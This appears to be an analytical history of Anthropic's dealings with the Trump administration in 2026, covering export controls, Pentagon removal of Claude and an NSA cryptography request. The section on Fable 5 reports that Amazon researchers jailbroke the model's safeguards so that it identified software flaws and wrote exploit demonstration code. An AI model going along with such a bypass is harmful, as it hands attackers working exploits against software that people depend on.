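In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing new members with the government. No published account shows that officials followed their objection with an order. On 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion about twice as large as the one it had proposed in April. It is unclear whether the White House had changed its mind or Anthropic had gone ahead regardless.

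By the end of April, White House officials wanted to make sure that other customers did not leave the government short of computing power. This was a marked change in attitude since Trump's order in February.

They also took a growing interest in who those customers were. The White House told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls around the beginning of June because the company had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that this was a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing a threat. Giving Mythos to federal agencies suited both sides, but they disagreed about who else should have it, and that disagreement soon became much more serious.

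### Fable 5 and the warning from Amazon

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including classifiers that blocked most requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing members could use it.

Two days later, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person cited in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross met other senior officials to discuss the problem before the government acted on Friday 12 June.

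Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 security and technology professionals soon signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Security experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

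The two sides also disagreed about whether the government had approved the release. A source told Axios that officials had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and that Anthropic had "received explicit approval to deploy". An administration official said Anthropic had known that a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic had said at launch that it probably could not make any model jailbreak-proof.

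Some officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" an executive order on AI security that Trump had signed on 2 June. The order invited developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. The complaint is weak because the scheme was voluntary and only a week old when Fable 5 came out.

### Export controls on access to a model

At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei on 12 June to tell him export controls were coming, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. The company would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned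 of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relied on a copy that Bloomberg had seen.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. According to the US official, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising what the letter meant, and Lutnick told him that the goal was to take the models offline.

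Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and that this action did not meet that standard. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for transactions that would not otherwise require one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies his two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows controls where a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain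 countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds were doubtful, mainly because it is unclear whether using an AI model over the internet counts as exporting it. If a Canadian engineer asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a program, the model runs in a data centre and she receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let her run it herself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that giving customers remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some members thought it lacked that power.

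The government could answer that a model's replies reveal a great deal about it. A foreign company can train an imitation on enough of those replies, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this defence would succeed. People can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the export rules do not treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

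The order's worldwide scope was another problem. A regulation about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for stopping a British employee of Anthropic from using the company's own model. The government had a plausible reason to worry about foreign spies, given what Mythos could do, but the order covered far more people than that concern required. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

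Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's assessment of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and he acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. The government may well have run its own tests, since it had examined Fable 5 before the release. But if the jailbreak prompted the order, officials had only about a day after Jassy's call to assess it.

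### Brown, Lutnick and Cairncross

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross on the weekend after the order. On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France, Cairncross did not attend, and the meeting ended without agreement, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

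Lutnick had the most power over the outcome because he had signed the controls and could withdraw them. Cairncross's part is harder to judge. He held technical meetings with the company and others, and the security professionals addressed their open letter to both him and Lutnick. But Axios reported that his dispute with Bessent over the Treasury's role deepened during the June restrictions.

Brown's advantage was partly technical. One source told Axios that he could go through the model's behaviour "line‑by‑line" with government specialists. He may also have been easier for officials to deal with than Amodei. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said that Amodei had taken a "hands-off role" and that this had reduced friction. Axios' source denied that anyone had replaced Amodei. Lutnick's letters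 suggest that Brown became the main contact. Lutnick addressed the order of 12 June to Amodei, but he wrote to Brown when he eased the controls on 26 June and again when he lifted them.

Officials blamed Amodei and his company for much of the trouble. "They screwed us," one told Axios, after explaining that some people in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic a chance. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had first dismissed the jailbreak as "not a real issue", though a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem. Unnamed officials also portrayed Amodei as aloof and unavailable. Anthropic said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House's call (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*).

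The friction was probably real, because people on both sides described it, but it is less convincing as the cause of the controls. OpenAI had not had a comparable public quarrel with the administration, but it also limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers in late June at the government's request. Officials evidently worried about powerful models regardless of who made them. Bad relations may help explain why Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties while OpenAI got a request, but the timing matters too, because customers already had Anthropic's model and OpenAI had not yet released its own.

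### From Trump's remarks to the end of the controls

Trump changed his tone before his officials had settled the technical problem. He met Amodei at the G7 summit, and on 19 June Axios released interview remarks in which he said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat. He also said the company had "behaved very responsibly" and suggested that he might ease the restrictions (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). Only a week earlier, he had told Lutnick to act against the company. Trump's warmer tone after meeting Amodei is hard to reconcile with the claim that Amodei's personality was the main obstacle.

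The remarks did not lift the export controls or withdraw the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected its first changes as inadequate, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which he could change "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. An administration source now told Axios that the company had "worked positively with the government".

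Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

Anthropic published more detail, saying it had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier worked in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years.

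The stated purpose of the controls was to stop foreigners from using Fable 5, but none of these measures did that. The model returned worldwide, and Anthropic announced no nationality checks. This supports the US official's account that Lutnick mainly wanted the models offline until the government was satisfied with their safeguards, and it suggests that export law was just an available way to do that.

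The administration also kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but on 30 June it was still coordinating with the government over access for its other American and foreign partners. In July, Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure in Trump's order. The procedure was legally voluntary, but companies that had seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight might not have felt free to decline. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile" and argues that it weakened safety and governance worldwide.

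### What the April talks had to do with it

The June restrictions are good evidence that Amodei had not secured lasting goodwill in April. Wiles and Bessent, who had received him at the White House, were among the officials who discussed the jailbreak before the government acted, and neither is publicly known to have objected to the controls. The White House had mentioned "shared approaches and protocols" in its April statement, but eight weeks later the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. The improved relations may even have made the reaction worse. The official who said "They screwed us" was complaining on behalf of colleagues who had defended Anthropic and now felt foolish.

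The controls might also have lasted longer without the April talks. Bessent had worked with Wiles to renew contact with the company, and unnamed sources told Axios that he and Lutnick later helped defuse the June dispute. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government "over the past ten weeks" as officials developed the approach in Trump's executive order. Ten weeks earlier was 21 April, four days after the visit. The agencies Anthropic named included the Treasury, the Commerce Department and Cairncross's office, so by June Anthropic's staff already knew many of the officials who would decide when the models could return. When the controls ended, Wiles wrote on X that government and industry had "worked together in a way we have never seen before", as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.

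This evidence shows continued contact, but it does not show that the contact ended the controls. Anthropic had reason to emphasise cooperation, and "ten weeks" may be a round number. Lutnick and Brown, who did much of the negotiating, do not appear in the published accounts of the April meeting. The government had other reasons to lift the controls. Security experts and foreign allies had criticised them, a customer had sued, and businesses were replacing Fable 5 with rival models, some of them Chinese. Anthropic had also fixed the problem that Amazon found, which might have been enough by itself.

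The executive order of 2 June is a more likely result of the talks. Bessent helped get it finished, according to Axios, and Anthropic took part in discussions while officials were preparing it. But other technology companies and trade groups also took part, and Mythos would probably have pushed the White House towards some kind of review even if Amodei had not visited. The order set up a way to examine new models, but it did not end the dispute with the Pentagon, and the designation stayed in force.

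## Relations with Trump and the Pentagon from September to December 2026

Two months after Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models, he said publicly that he trusted the company. The Pentagon disagreed, and for the rest of the year it and the White House treated Anthropic very differently.

### Lutnick, Brown and a reply from the Pentagon

When Mike Allen of Axios asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 1 September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick replied, "We trust Anthropic," and explained, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Curi 2026, *Lutnick*).

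Lutnick did not list what he had asked for. His most obvious requests were those of June, so the company had presumably earned his trust by fixing a jailbreak and promising officials earlier access to new models. Neither concerned autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If the company regained favour by doing what he asked, it could presumably lose it by refusing his next request.

Allen had asked about Amodei personally, but Lutnick answered about the company before adding, "So the answer is: Yes." By then Tom Brown, the co-founder who had negotiated with Lutnick in June, was doing much of the talking for Anthropic. On 2 September Lutnick told Brown, "I don't think they know you so well," as he introduced him to G20 ministers at a meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina.

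Brown used the occasion to support the administration's policies. "I really love Trump's post from earlier this week," he said, referring to the president's defence of data centres. He said data centres produced jobs and tax revenue, and that companies now designed them to add power to the grid. He also mentioned Anthropic's support for the administration's ratepayer pledge, which is meant to stop data centres from pushing up household electricity bills.

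This required little sacrifice from Anthropic, because it needs data centres as much as its competitors do. Brown evidently thought some praise was worth giving, though his remarks fell far short of the "dictator-style praise" that Amodei had scorned in his leaked message. In the remarks Curi reported, Brown did not offer to change either of the two use restrictions.

Emil Michael answered Lutnick on 3 September, writing on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). He ended the post with "Thank you for your attention to this matter!", a phrase Trump often uses in his posts.

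Michael was right about the law. Judge Lin had struck down one designation the week before, but the other was still in force. Lutnick could not have removed it, because the decision was Hegseth's. Trump could have told Hegseth to withdraw it, but it had stayed in force even after Trump said in June that he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat.

### Trump's dinner with Amodei

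On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Trump rejected the idea in a series of social media posts and named Amodei in one of them, according to *“Let’s go and let’s win”: Trump dined with Anthropic’s Amodei* (Constantin, 2026).

This disagreement was broader than the one over military contracts. After the April meeting, Anthropic had listed America's lead in the AI race among the priorities it shared with the government. Trump could fairly ask how a company that wanted everyone to slow down shared his goal of winning, since the two aims conflict unless America's rivals slow down as well.

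Trump invited Amodei to a private dinner at the White House on Sunday 27 September. A scheduling conflict had kept Amodei from a state dinner the previous week, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google sat near the president. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump personally invited Amodei after the state dinner.

The two men had met at the G7 summit in June, but this was their first one-on-one meeting. Anthropic had raised the idea months earlier. A senior official, also unnamed, said some people had advised against the meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

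A few hours before the dinner, reporters asked Trump about it at a golf tournament near Chicago. He said that he and Amodei would discuss the call for a slowdown, and gave his own view: "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win.'" Two days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's remaining designation, which excluded Anthropic as a security risk.

In April, Trump told reporters that he had "no idea" about Amodei's visit to the White House. In September, he personally invited Amodei there. This was progress for Anthropic in repairing its relations with the administration, and it came even though Trump and Amodei disagreed publicly about a central question in AI policy.

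### The campaign against Amodei

In the week before the dinner, Axios reported, some of Trump's allies tried to limit what they saw as the damage by sending the White House talking points about Amodei's involvement in effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported work on the risks of AI.

Opponents of Amodei also circulated a longer attack, a brief that accused him of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties". Curi (2026) reviewed it for *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*. The White House had not produced the brief, and its origin was unclear. A source familiar with the White House said that its writers wanted Trump to read it and that he probably would see it. They imitated his writing style, adding "WRONG!" after stating that Amodei had expected AI to wipe out half of entry-level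 office jobs "as soon as this year".

The brief's first charge has some basis, because Amodei had criticised Trump before the 2024 election and again in the leaked message. The second leaves out the Republicans whom Anthropic had hired or put on its board. The line about jobs is a poor argument, because "as soon as" gives the earliest date in a forecast, and passing that date does not prove the forecast wrong.

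The paper also cited the military dispute as proof that Amodei "doesn't trust President Trump". That argument would have appealed to a president who values loyalty. Amodei may well distrust Trump, but the dispute is not very good proof of it, because Anthropic had imposed the two restrictions since agencies began using Claude in 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

The dinner went ahead. One source told Curi that the White House was "trying to get everyone seated at the table". Anthropic was hard to leave out because it was one of a few companies building the most advanced models, investors valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars, and it planned to go public soon.

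Much less is known about what the dinner achieved. Constantin confirmed the next day, citing Semafor, that it had taken place, but did not report what the two men said. Two days after the dinner, Trump was due to host AI chief executives with House Speaker Mike Johnson and to launch an AI-powered government website. Brown was expected to represent Anthropic.

In *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO*, Goddard (2026) quoted the Washington Post's summary of the disagreement, which was that Trump wanted to accelerate AI development while Anthropic had called for "greater caution and guardrails". Before the dinner, a White House official promised in a comment to Axios that America would "lead the world in Super Intelligence" while protecting consumers, and did not suggest that Trump was reconsidering the pace.

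The dinner did not keep Claude in the military. Eight days later, the Pentagon said that it had stopped using the model.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Hegseth had said in June that Anthropic was out of the Pentagon "forever", but removing its products took longer than planned. Trump's six-month phase-out ended in late August, and the Pentagon's 180-day deadline passed in the first days of September.

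On 10 September Michael told reporters at a defence industry conference that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him as saying that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon roughly met this second timetable. According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the department said on 5 October that it no longer used Claude.

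The BBC reported this first. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of the BBC report, the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but fell about two months behind because Claude was built into several systems. If the work ended around the time of the statement, the delay was closer to five weeks.

Accounts conflict over when the Pentagon stopped using Claude in Maven, the Palantir platform that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Michael said in September that the department had moved "all of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work" to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude remained in use there for longer. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), Prensa Libre's reprint of the BBC's Spanish-language report, also presents the move as recent.

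Michael may have meant that Palantir had switched its main service over, while some users or connected systems took longer. He had also led the failed negotiations, which gave him a reason to make the change sound quick and easy. The BBC's sources were anonymous, so their interests are harder to judge. The disagreement matters because Maven was where Claude was most useful in operations. If Michael was right, the military had managed without Claude in its main intelligence platform since the summer or earlier, but if the BBC's sources were right, it had kept relying on Claude there while its lawyers were calling Anthropic a security risk.

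By mid-October, the Pentagon and its contractor Palantir had no public disagreement about the result. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar was well placed to know, but Palantir sells Maven and would not want customers to think it worked worse without Claude.

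### What the military lost and gained

Michael said the transition had "been great". According to him, Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He gave no measurements, and the comparison may have been unfair to Anthropic because the military had been using older versions of Claude.

In February, Amodei had said that officers feared losing Claude would set them back by six to twelve months or more. The removal took a little over seven months. The officers could still have been right, because replacing a model may not restore everything people could do with it, but neither Michael nor Sankar acknowledged any lasting loss.

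An unnamed US official was less positive about the Pentagon's AI tools, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Most of the complaint was about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. The official could not connect other software to it, build agents on it or use it in an email inbox. Claude would have had the same limits on the platform, so the complaint was not a strong argument for bringing it back. The military was apparently working on the limit on agents, since a task force had trained sailors in Hawaii to build them in July. Another official liked the platform enough to turn away staff who had not run their work through AI at least once.

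Michael's better argument was that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading company changes so often. The Pentagon now had several suppliers and could switch if one fell behind or refused a request, but excluding Anthropic still left it with one fewer of the best models to choose from.

The change also weakened the objection that an unelected company was making military policy, which was strongest when Anthropic's model was the only one on the classified systems. By October, commanders had alternatives, and Anthropic's terms limited only the use of its own product. Anthropic's bargaining position had also weakened, because the Pentagon no longer needed an agreement to keep its systems running.

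Other contractors still had reason to worry about the designation. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 21 October that 17 former officials from both parties had backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They warned that the September ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the agency had made the request weeks earlier (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA also wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with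 the agency.

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, governments and ordinary websites rely on encryption that an outsider could break only by solving mathematical problems thought to be too hard in practice. If AI finds a much faster way to solve one of those problems, an attacker might be able to read private messages or impersonate a bank.

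In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traced the discussions to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei did not identify his sources.

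Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat.

The White House shared the statement on X, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's choice to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". In February, Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

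The NSA's request is weaker evidence that relations with the Pentagon had improved. The agency was not buying anything from Anthropic, and it had to deal with whoever had made the discoveries. OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, received the same request. Still, the NSA depended on Anthropic to report its findings honestly and keep them from foreign spies. That dependence is hard to reconcile with the fear of sabotage in Michael's original case for the designation, but it fits his later view that Anthropic could be unsuitable as a military supplier and still useful as a cybersecurity partner.

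The request also complicates Trump's answer to Amodei. In September Trump had rejected a general slowdown in AI, but within about two months his administration was asking leading companies to stop one line of research because they were moving too fast. Officials had accepted that some AI research could be dangerous enough to delay. Still, a pause in cryptography is much narrower than what Amodei wanted, and they could support it on national security grounds without accepting his wider argument.

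According to VandeHei, the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not say whose models they were, and he did not establish whether all the companies had agreed to pause their cryptography work.
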